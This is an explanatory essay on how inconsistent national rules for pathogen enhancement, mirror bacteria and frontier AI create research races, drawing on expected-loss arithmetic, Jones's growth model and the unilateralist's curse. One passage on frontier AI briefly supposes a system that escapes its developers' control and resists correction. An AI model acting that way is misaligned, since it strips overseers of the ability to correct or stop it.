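# Inconsistent national rules on AI and biotechnology research, and the races they create

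## Why one country's research rules matter to the rest

Each country regulates its own research, but some research could cause harm worldwide. People infected by a virus that escapes from a laboratory can carry it abroad. Once a company posts the trained parameters of an AI model online, people in any country can download and run it. People in a country with strict rules therefore face risks that other governments have chosen to allow. Researchers who study inconsistent national rules ask whether rival countries rush one another into dangerous work, and whether governments that would all prefer restraint can agree on it.

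### Basic terms

Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophe can be far less severe. In *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Patrick and Barton cite a Johns Hopkins University exercise suggesting that an engineered bioweapon could kill up to 150 million people. That would be one of the worst events in history, but more than 98 per cent of humanity would survive it. Patrick and Barton call the likelihood of an engineered pathogen wiping out humanity "vanishingly low".

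Nobody can measure such likelihoods directly. Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and he added that these figures depend heavily on subjective judgment. He also argued that very small estimates deserve distrust because the analysis behind them may be wrong. For example, a safety study might put the chance of disaster at one in a million. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the study contains a serious mistake, and a one in 100 chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. The one in 1,000 and the one in 100 are also guesses, so a regulator who accepts Bostrom's argument has reason to doubt the study's estimate but no better one to replace it.

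An external cost is harm that a decision causes to people other than the one who made it. In 2016, as Patrick and Barton recount, a graduate student at Washington University pricked her finger while working on a vaccine against chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes carry. She fell ill, but the accident harmed no one else. In 1979, anthrax from a secret Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk killed seventy of the city's residents, who had no say in what the plant did. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the deaths stayed local. With a contagious agent, the external cost could also fall on other countries.

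Dual-use research produces results that can be used for good or harm. In a recent example described by Chelsea Francek (2026) in *The use of AI in biotechnology is changing faster than the rules*, researchers used AI to design new viruses that infect only bacteria, and these quickly overcame antibiotic-resistant strains of *E. coli*. Someone else could misuse the same technology. Since much of biology is dual-use in this broad sense, advisers to the US government defined a narrower class, "dual-use research of concern", which covers work whose products or knowledge others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

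In a research race, each side speeds up risky work because it expects a rival to finish first. Two laboratories that hurry for other reasons are not racing. A country can race against a rival that has not started if its officials believe the rival has.

### Three kinds of risky research

Enhancing a pathogen means altering a virus or bacterium so that it spreads more easily, causes worse disease or infects new hosts. Scientists often call this gain-of-function research, although the phrase also covers much harmless genetics. "Dangerous gain-of-function research" is the US policy term for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. The best-known case dates from 2011, when scientists reported making H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. *The Evolution of United States Governance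 Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts that H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but did not pass from person to person. Supporters hope such research will reveal which mutations to look for and allow vaccines, drugs and tests to be ready before an outbreak, as *Dual use and gain-of-function research* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2025) explains. Opponents fear that an enhanced virus will escape, or that somebody will use the published method as a recipe. Scientists split openly in 2014, after leading US government laboratories reported a series of safety lapses, including a shipment of live anthrax. The Cambridge Working Group, made up of scientists, wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had credibly quantified the risks. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that such research "can be performed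 safely and is essential", and that nobody can weigh its risks and benefits accurately because its results are so often unexpected. The two groups disagreed about the odds of a pandemic and the value of the knowledge, and hardly discussed extinction.

Mirror bacteria do not exist. They would be bacteria made of molecules of the opposite handedness to those of natural life, in which amino acids are almost all "left-handed" and sugars "right-handed". The World Health Organization, in WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), puts the ability to create mirror life at least a decade away and sees few benefits in it. Mirror bacteria could manufacture mirror-image molecules, which are promising as long-lasting drugs, but chemists may be able to make enough of those without them. The fear, which led a group of scientists to warn in 2024 against ever creating such organisms,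 rests on how living things recognise one another. Immune systems, predators and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly work by a handed fit between molecules, and a mirror cell would not fit. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, compare the likely effect on patients with two rare inherited disorders that disable parts of the immune system, each of which kills 40 per cent or more of those who have it despite aggressive treatment. They expect mirror bacteria to get past more defences than either disorder removes. (Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, an organisation concerned with these risks.)

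Other scientists doubt that mirror bacteria could survive outside a laboratory, because most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington says that they would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage". *Ecological constraints to mirror life*, a 2026 preprint, uses mathematical models of ecosystems to reach a similar view, calling it "highly unlikely" that mirror organisms would establish themselves widely. Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on “Ecological constraints to mirror life”*, reply that the answer depends on what kills bacteria in the model. In an invented example, natural bacteria in a pond divide once a day on average and die at the same rate, with predators and viruses causing 70% of the deaths. A mirror strain short of food divides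 only half as often, but predators and viruses don't attack it, so each cell has 0.5 births a day against 0.3 deaths, and the strain spreads. If every death instead comes from causes that affect both kinds equally, the mirror strain has 0.5 births a day against one death and disappears. Agashe and colleagues point out that the preprint's own models allow invasion once they include a predator that eats only natural bacteria. This is a strong reply to the preprint's sweeping conclusion, but it leaves open how many real environments resemble the first case. The comment and the 2024 warning share several authors.

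Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Much of the hope for it is that it will speed up science. Patrick and Barton expect AI to let biologists search enormous bodies of data and run automated experiments faster than ordinary trial and error allows. One fear is misuse. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the US Senate in 2023 that AI might, within two to three years, give unskilled people the means to mount large-scale biological attacks. That period has passed, but it is hard to tell whether he was right, because a capability can exist without anyone using it. Another fear is loss of control, in which developers build a system more capable than they are, fail to give it the aims they intended, and then cannot stop it. Bostrom listed machine intelligence among the likely sources of existential risk in 2012, though he admitted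 that the scenarios were rather speculative. AI has advanced a long way since then, but researchers still disagree about how soon a system could outdo people at nearly everything, and whether it would resist correction if it did. Some of the people who voice these fears, including Amodei, still choose to build the models.

### What a national rule can reach

A government can regulate research by territory, by funding or by access to its market. Most of them mix the three.

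A territorial rule binds everyone who works inside the country, whatever their nationality and whoever funds them. Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000, which set up a regulator to manage the risks of gene technology, is one example. Such a law can cover all the relevant research inside the country if its definitions keep up with the science, but other governments decide whether the same experiment is legal in their own countries.

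A funding rule attaches conditions to a government's grants. These conditions can apply abroad, because a grant can go to a foreign laboratory, but they don't bind a scientist who takes no public money, even at home. For instance, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research anywhere, but notes that stopping all such work by US entities would take new legislation. According to Epstein, earlier US policies on enhanced pathogens had the same limit.

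A market-access rule, such as the European Union's AI Act, sets conditions that producers, including foreign ones, must meet before they sell in a country. Companies that want to reach that country's customers have to comply, so a rule in a large market can affect companies in many other countries. The rule does not bind a company that sells only elsewhere, and it has little effect on research that never becomes a product.

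International law does not fill the gaps between these national rules. Patrick and Barton find no comprehensive global framework for the risks of bioengineering, only a patchwork of treaties, organisations and networks. The main treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, prohibits biological agents that have no peaceful purpose, so it does not stop a laboratory with a poor safety record from enhancing a virus to design a vaccine.

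Suppose countries A and B each have one laboratory that does a certain experiment on a contagious virus, and each laboratory has a 1 per cent chance per year of an accident that starts a pandemic in both countries. The yearly chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99 per cent. If A bans the experiment and B still allows it, the risk to A's citizens nearly halves, to 1 per cent. But an accident in B would still reach them, and they give up whatever their own laboratory would have discovered.

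That assumes nobody in B reacts to the ban. If A's scientists move to B and open a second laboratory there, the risk returns to 1.99 per cent, and A's inspectors can no longer visit either site. If B's government sees A's absence as a chance to take the lead and pays for four laboratories, the risk rises to 3.9 per cent, leaving A's citizens in more danger than before the ban. B might instead be persuaded by A's reasons and stop too, which would reduce the risk to zero. These calculations don't show which outcome is most common.

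### From a permitted experiment to a race

The argument that inconsistent rules are dangerous has four steps. First, a scientist, company or ministry judges that a risky project is worth it for them. Second, a jurisdiction lets them proceed, because its officials agree or because it has no rule on the subject. Third, rivals who learn of the work or suspect it start their own or spend less time on precautions. Fourth, no country can now remove the danger by stopping alone, so restraint requires an agreement in which each party trusts the others to comply. The sequence can stop at any step. A permissive law does no damage if nobody wants to do the experiment, and if rivals ignore the work, the risk comes from one laboratory rather than from a race.

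People who make this argument often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The difference in rules is the easiest point to establish, because anyone can compare the laws. Francek describes European gene-technology rules that long ranked among the strictest in the world and are now loosening for lower-risk techniques. In the United States, several agencies divide regulation of the field, and a gene-edited mushroom fell outside the Department of Agriculture's oversight because it did not meet the department's definition of a regulated article. These examples are not evidence that any scientist relocated or rushed their work.

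The claim that differences in rules cause racing is much harder to prove, because it is about people's reasons. Giordano and DiEuliis write that a domestic ban on gain-of-function research cannot oblige other nations to follow, and that it may open opportunities for competitors and adversaries. The first point follows from how jurisdiction works, but the second is a prediction, and they name no country that stepped up such research because another had stopped. Racing also happens without any difference in rules. Two companies under the same law can race each other, and so can two countries with equally lax laws. Uniform rules would slow either pair only if those rules were strict.

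Racing raises existential risk only if haste makes an accident or misuse more likely and the resulting harm could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A race to enhance pathogens could make a terrible pandemic more likely yet, if Patrick and Barton are right, barely change the odds of extinction. The harm feared from mirror bacteria is large enough, but creating them offers so little benefit that it is unclear why anyone would race to do it. Frontier AI offers great commercial and military rewards, which give a clear motive to race, but it is uncertain whether the resulting systems would be as dangerous as some of their own developers fear.

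## How national interest and profit make a grave risk look worth taking

A project can be a good bet for the country or company that runs it and a bad one for everyone else. A self-interested actor goes ahead when its own gain exceeds the probability of disaster multiplied by its own share of the loss. For the world as a whole, the project is worth the risk only if the total gain exceeds that probability multiplied by the total loss.

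Suppose a project would bring a country $10 billion but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion worldwide. The country would bear 5 per cent of that cost, or $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $1 billion and the project looks worthwhile. The world's expected loss is $20 billion, of which $19 billion falls on other countries. Unless those countries gain more than $10 billion from the project, it makes the world poorer on average.

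This can happen even when everyone is careful and honest. The country gains on balance at any probability below 1 in 100, but if nobody else benefits, the risk is not worth taking for the world as a whole at any probability above 1 in 2,000. The country's officials therefore have little reason to find out whether the true figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 200, since they would go ahead either way. Counting only one's own gains and losses can also lead to too little research. For example, a company may drop a vaccine that would save lives everywhere if it cannot charge for most of the benefit.

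Companies have a further reason to discount disasters. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the money they put into a company but do not owe its debts. Suppose the project belongs to a company worth $100 billion, which would be liable for the entire $20 trillion. It could pay only $100 billion, and the victims would bear the rest. The owners' expected loss is $100 million, a tenth of the country's in the first example. They would expect to profit from the $10 billion gain at any probability of disaster below 10 per cent. Higher damages would not deter them, because the company could not pay.

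The owners of a more valuable company have more to lose. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a stock market flotation could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, so its owners could lose up to a tenth of the $20 trillion in the example. Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies that go public will have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. Disclosure helps people decide whether to buy the shares, but it does not protect bystanders, who face the danger either way.

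### When the loss is extinction

Limited liability stops mattering if everyone dies, because no court or creditor would remain. The person who makes the decision would die too, but that may not make them careful enough for everybody, because people routinely accept small chances of death. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a typical American estimate of about $10 million for the value of a 40-year-old's life. Economists infer such figures from what people accept in return for small risks, so $10 million implies that a typical person would take a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for about $10,000. A scientist or company founder who expects fame or a fortune might gladly take that chance. For 8 billion people, the same chance amounts to 8 million expected deaths, or $80 trillion at $10 million each.

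A government considers more than one person's life, but often only the lives of its own citizens. If they make up 5 per cent of humanity, it leaves out 95 per cent of the deaths a global catastrophe could cause.

The physicist Adrian Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) applied this sort of arithmetic to a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States. Some people feared that its collisions might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then 6 billion, and got up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel of physicists at CERN, the European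 laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". The true risk may well have been zero, and the physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think so. But Kent was disputing the claim that the limit would be reassuring on its own, and his argument succeeds.

Counting future generations makes the gap far wider. Kent supposed that humanity might keep roughly its present numbers for the billion years of life that the Earth has left. With lifespans of 100 years, extinction would then prevent about 10<sup>17</sup> lives, about 10 million times the number of people alive today. Some people will refuse to count these lives because they think that people who never exist lose nothing, and Kent admitted that it is hard to say who bears the loss. But if these lives do count, almost the whole loss falls on people who cannot vote, sue or buy shares.

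Rivalry adds another distortion, because a government may count falling behind as a disaster in itself. Suppose a government's project would certainly beat a rival's but has a 5 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe. Officials think the rival has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding if they abandon the project, and they consider domination by that rival half as bad as the catastrophe. The expected harm from stopping is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent of a catastrophe, compared with 5 per cent from continuing, so they continue. If they consider domination only a twentieth as bad, the expected harm from stopping is 2 per cent of a catastrophe, and they stop. Adding a 5 per cent risk from the rival's own project changes neither choice.

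The decision depends on how officials rank two outcomes they have never experienced, and people in other countries may rank them differently. A citizen of a neutral country faces the same 5 per cent risk but may not care much which rival wins.

### Compton's threshold

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and set the whole atmosphere alight. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory of the American atomic bomb project. The novelist Pearl Buck published Compton's recollection of their conversation in 1959. By her account, Compton said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. She added that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster were more than about three in a million, and that calculation put it slightly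 lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the main passages of Buck's account.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. A leader who counted only living people could defend that risk in a war that was killing millions a year. With Kent's figure for future lives, the same chance means an expected loss of 300 billion lives, which no wartime advantage could plausibly outweigh.

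There are good reasons to doubt the number. Buck published it 17 years after the event, in her own paraphrase. Kent notes that the physicists' report on the question, completed in 1946, contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem in 1942, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, reprints a 1991 interview in which Bethe says Compton never saw the calculations. Horgan also published a comment by historian Alex Wellerstein, who suspects that Bethe was by then playing down how much concern remained in 1945.

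Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, and Kent infers that he probably did say it. If so, the figure shows roughly how much risk to humanity one senior official thought acceptable to win a war, though it is no guide to the physics. The public had no part in deciding how much risk was acceptable.

### The 2011 flu op-ed

The American health officials who defended the H5N1 ferret experiments set no threshold. At the end of 2011, Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, and Anthony Fauci and Gary Nabel, who held senior posts there, published a Washington Post op-ed entitled "A flu virus risk worth taking". Physics Today's *New York Times, Washington Post examine science's bird flu dilemma* (2012) quotes their case at length. Besides the usual hopes for vaccines and drugs, they stressed that the research might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain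 a few months sooner than ordinary surveillance would, and use those months to slow the outbreak.

They conceded that a dangerous strain could arise in ways the laboratory had not predicted, and that the altered virus might not behave in people as it did in ferrets. On whether the benefits outweighed the risks, they wrote that "the answer is not simple".

Most of the benefits described in *A flu virus risk worth taking* would reach people in every country, so the officials were not trading foreign lives for a national advantage. But they were judging research that their own agency had helped to pay for, as Almendron's copy of the article shows. The article also gives no estimate of the chance of an accident or of the number of lives the knowledge might save, so a reader could not check the claim in its title.

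An article in Scientific American opposing the experiments cites preliminary work that puts the chance of an accidental pandemic at 0.01 to 0.1 per cent for each year that a laboratory studies transmissible, virulent flu. Such a pandemic could kill millions, according to the article. If it killed 5 million, the expected deaths would be 500 to 5,000 per laboratory-year. A few months' warning of a natural pandemic might save more people than that, so the estimate alone does not determine whether the experiments are justified, but it does show how large a benefit they would need to deliver. The article calls the hope of preparing vaccines in advance "highly problematic".

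### How much risk faster growth could justify

Jones, an economist at Stanford, models how much existential risk a society should accept in return for the wealth that AI might create. He imagines a planner who cares about everyone equally, which removes the gap between private and global interest. He uses the model to explore what the answer depends on, and calls his risk figures "completely made up".

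In the first version, AI raises consumption per person by 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1 per cent risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain, so the planner uses the AI. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the equivalent loss is 12 per cent, and the planner switches the AI off at once.

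As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. At a 1 per cent risk, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and measure it with a number called gamma (γ), which is higher when the value falls faster.

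When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c) times consumption. This reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4, or when people consume about 55 times as much as today. That takes 40 years at 10 per cent growth, and humanity has a 33 per cent chance of dying out in that time.

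When γ is 2, well-being on Jones's scale is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It is 6 today and could never pass 7, even with unlimited wealth. A year of life is worth 7c − 1 times consumption, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent. The planner stops at that point, after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk. When γ is 3, the acceptable risk is about 2 per cent.

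In the second version, society faces the risk of extinction once, when it adopts the AI, instead of every year. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With it, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes unlimited immediately, and the death rate may also halve, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept in each case.

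| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives make so much difference because their value does not level off as the value of extra consumption does. A rich person gains little from more consumption but a great deal from another century of life, and Jones notes that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk.

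In this model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, as Kent's reasoning would suggest. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent, because every later generation lives longer too. Jones gives a simpler case in which births stay constant and lifespans double, so the population doubles. A planner who adds up well-being would then accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction. Many people would see that as a reason to distrust adding up well-being in this way. Giving the future less weight can also favour taking the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity, points out that a planner who discounts the future might choose rapid growth even if it made eventual extinction certain.

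Jones observes that poor people have more to gain from higher consumption than rich people do, and so would accept larger gambles. The governments of a poor country and a rich one could therefore both follow his model in good faith and write different laws.

Everyone in the model shares in the growth, but if most of it goes to the owners of a few companies, the rest of humanity bears the risk for little reward. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that this could lower the acceptable risk.

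### AI leaders who see a large risk and continue

Several people who build frontier AI have publicly estimated its risk. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei sees a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has said up to 20 per cent. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has himself said 10 to 20 per cent, calls any such number a gut feeling. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says in the same article that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

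The estimates also cover different outcomes. "Really, really badly" could include outcomes well short of extinction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 researchers gave a 12 per cent chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030. They counted as a catastrophe anything that killed over a million people or did $100 billion of damage, so their answers cannot confirm or refute Amodei's figure.

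The leaders give various reasons for carrying on. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, Amodei believes the benefits outweigh the risks and puts the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75 per cent. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calls the underlying risk "pretty high" but expects humanity to rally against the danger as it grows. That prediction fails if everyone leaves the rallying to somebody else. Musk said the outcome would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. That reasoning takes account of his own life and curiosity, but not of the people who would rather not take part.

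Jones's table can be used as a rough test of Amodei's reason. If the entire 25 per cent were a risk of extinction, it would be several times higher than wealth alone could justify when γ is 2 or 3, but just within the limit if AI also doubled human lifespans. The case for continuing at such odds therefore depends heavily on medical advances. It also assumes that waiting would not make the technology safer, since the model doesn't include an option to delay and reduce the risk.

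A company leader might reply that the danger exists whether or not their company takes part. Suppose rivals would build the technology anyway, at a 25 per cent risk. If a more careful company joins them and lowers the risk to 24 per cent, it saves an expected 80 million lives. If its arrival makes everyone hurry and the risk rises to 26 per cent, an expected 80 million more people die. The leaders' published estimates are for the total risk, so we cannot tell from them whether joining would raise or lower it.

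When Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote about the danger in September 2026, many took his post for a blunder or "fear marketing" ahead of the company's flotation, Axios reported. The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes such warnings at face value. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It campaign site, he compares the AI race to the Cold War race to build larger nuclear bombs, "except worse", because even the chief executives admit that the winner might cause human extinction. Both readings are compatible with a strong profit motive, since a leader who believes in the danger can still stand to gain a fortune from going ahead.

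### The cost of delay

Some grave risks are worth taking, because delay also causes deaths. On Jones's figures, if AI would halve a death rate of 1 per cent, each year of waiting would mean 40 million more deaths in a population of 8 billion. Counting only people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. A safety programme that lowered the risk by one point would save 80 million expected lives and justify the wait, while one that lowered it by a tenth of a point would save 8 million and would not. Anyone who accepts Kent's figure for future generations would wait for a far smaller reduction in risk.

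The argument also applies to pathogens, since natural pandemics will kill people while scientists hold back from research that might have helped prepare for them. Kent accepted that benefits can justify a risk of catastrophe, but insisted that anyone who relies on those benefits must say so openly and stop calling the risk negligible. They also have to show that the benefits are real and that there is no safer way to get them. The case for mirror bacteria would probably fail both tests, because few benefits are expected and a chemical substitute may be possible.

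## Why the most optimistic decision-maker settles the outcome

Laboratories and governments that ignore harm to outsiders will take too many risks. But dangerous projects can also go ahead too often when everyone involved cares only about the common good, because people make honest mistakes about risk and it takes only one of them to start a project. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse.

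"The Unilateralist's Curse" compares the problem to the "winner's curse" in auctions. If many bidders each estimate what an item is worth, the highest estimate is probably too high, and the bidder who made it wins and overpays. Similarly, the person most likely to carry out a risky project is the one who is most optimistic about it, but if that person is wrong, everyone suffers. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

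### How the chance of a mistake grows

Suppose any of N actors could carry out a project alone. The project's true value to the world is v, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each actor estimates v with an independent random error that averages zero, and goes ahead if their estimate is above zero.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is less than x. If the project is harmful, an actor holds back as long as their error is less than −v, the amount that would raise the estimate to zero. This has probability F(−v). All N actors hold back with probability F(−v)<sup>N</sup>, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

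P = 1 − F(−v)<sup>N</sup>

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value, v, is −1, F(1) is 0.841, so a lone actor goes ahead wrongly 16 per cent of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.841<sup>5</sup>, or 58 per cent. The table also gives the figures for a project that is twice as harmful.

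| Number of actors | Chance it goes ahead if v = −1 | Chance it goes ahead if v = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

As N rises, the group is more likely to include somebody who is badly wrong, even though each actor is still right about the milder project 84 per cent of the time.

In this model, the more harmful project is less likely to go ahead because someone would have to make a larger error to think it was good. That protection weakens if people disagree widely about the size of the harm. If their errors were twice as large, the chances in the last column would rise to those in the middle one. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, expects people to disagree widely about very rare disasters because they have little data on them and must rely on models.

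### Twenty regulators instead of one

Suppose twenty countries each have five laboratories that could carry out the project with a value of −1. If all hundred laboratories decide for themselves, at least one is practically certain to go ahead. If each country's regulator decides for its own laboratories, N falls to 20 and the chance is 97 per cent. A single decision for the whole world would reduce it to 16 per cent. National laws therefore help much less than a common rule would. Bostrom and colleagues write that deferring to national laws would "merely create a new unilateralist situation between nations", in which the country with the most favourable view of the project is the most likely to allow it.

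One country can do little about this by itself. If it bans the project, nineteen regulators remain, and the chance that the project goes ahead falls by less than one percentage point. If ten of the twenty countries agree to decide together, there are eleven separate decisions and the chance is 85 per cent. Even if nineteen decide together and one stays out, the chance is still 29 per cent. These figures assume that somebody in every country wants to do the project if the law allows it, which will often be false.

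These figures also depend on regulators making independent mistakes. In practice, regulators read the same journals and often consult the same experts, so the effective number of decision-makers is smaller than the number of countries. If the twenty regulators fall into five groups, each relying on a single adviser, the chance that at least one gets it wrong drops to 58 per cent. If half the variance in every regulator's error comes from a source they all share, the chance is about 65 per cent, roughly the same as for six independent regulators. If all twenty rely entirely on one study, they are effectively a single decision-maker, and the chance falls to 16 per cent. Any mistake would then be shared by all twenty, so their agreement would be no more reassuring than the study itself.

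### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They call this the principle of conformity and suggest several ways to follow it. The table uses the same model to compare ways five actors might decide. It includes a beneficial project because a rule that stopped all research would seem faultless if the table covered only harmful ones.

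| How the five decide | Chance a harmful project goes ahead (v = −1) | Chance a beneficial project goes ahead (v = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts alone | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They pool their estimates | 1% | 99% |
| Any one can veto | under 0.1% | 42% |

Sharing information works best here because independent errors partly cancel out, so the average of five estimates typically has less than half the error of a single one. But sharing takes time, and the actors may not know who the others are. Sharing may also be what they disagree about, for instance when scientists must decide whether to reveal a way of making a virus more contagious. And people who have seen the same facts often still disagree.

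Actors who cannot talk to one another can still correct their own estimates by asking what the project is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when good and bad projects are equally common, four actors do best if each goes ahead only when their estimate is above 1. A project with a value of −1 then goes ahead 9 per cent of the time instead of 50, and a project with a value of +1 still goes ahead 94 per cent of the time. In practice, few people reason this way, and they would have to know roughly how many others could act.

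Deferring to the group requires less reasoning from each person. A scientist can still believe an experiment is worthwhile but let a majority, or a body the group has set up, decide whether to run it. Molecular biologists did something like this in 1974 and 1975, when they paused some genetic engineering until they had agreed on guidelines. If no vote is possible, each actor can try to predict the outcome of one and act on that prediction.

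It is hard to decide who should vote. Polling only those able to do the experiment leaves out most of the people who would bear the risk. It may also favour going ahead, because people who thought the work was a bad idea may never have acquired the skills for it. But outsiders may lack essential information, and Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) point out in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that nobody can explain a dangerous discovery to the whole electorate without releasing it. A majority can also reflect just one person's opinion. A commenter on the online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90 per cent of people take their views from one guru.

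Giving the decision to one body removes the bias towards action, even if that body is no wiser than anyone else. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule, under which the tallest person able to act decides for everyone. With one body deciding, the harmful project still has a 16 per cent chance of going ahead, so it matters how the body reaches its decisions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that a committee drawn from several institutions would be less likely than any one of them to take risks, whether by accident or on purpose, but adds that governing jointly does not guarantee better outcomes.

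### The case against restraint

If one national regulator wrongly rejects a vaccine trial, researchers in other countries can still run it, but a world regulator that made the same mistake would stop it everywhere. A world regulator could also misuse its authority. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues warned that discouraging people from acting alone might strengthen groups that are already powerful. Their example was a cartel of mafia bosses, which is less dangerous if any member might leave.

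If any one actor can veto a project, the problem is reversed and the most pessimistic actor settles the outcome. Suppose a beneficial project with a value of +1 needs the consent of all twenty countries, and each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. Only 3 per cent of such projects would survive. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as a reversed form of the unilateralist's curse, and mention treaties that every signatory must ratify and the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. A rule requiring every country's consent to risky biology experiments would therefore prevent nearly all the harmful ones, but also most of the useful ones.

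Another objection, which Bostrom and colleagues concede, is that dissenters acting alone began much of what people now regard as progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. The essay defending unilateral action adds Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as examples, and argues that punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of new ideas already hold people back from acting alone. It also argues that in fields such as weapons technology, the dangers are widely understood and well-meaning individuals are a minor factor.

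Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that the unilateralist's curse may once have offset excessive deference to authority, and that scientists defer less today because they win prizes for being first. Neither suggestion settles whether acting alone has done more good than harm. But few of these dissenters could have killed millions of people by being wrong, so their record is weak evidence about whether researchers should decide alone to enhance pathogens.

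Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. He worries more about rare catastrophes, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where there may be no later check to catch a mistake. He says scientists defended the 2011 flu experiments with internal reviews and general arguments designed for ordinary research.

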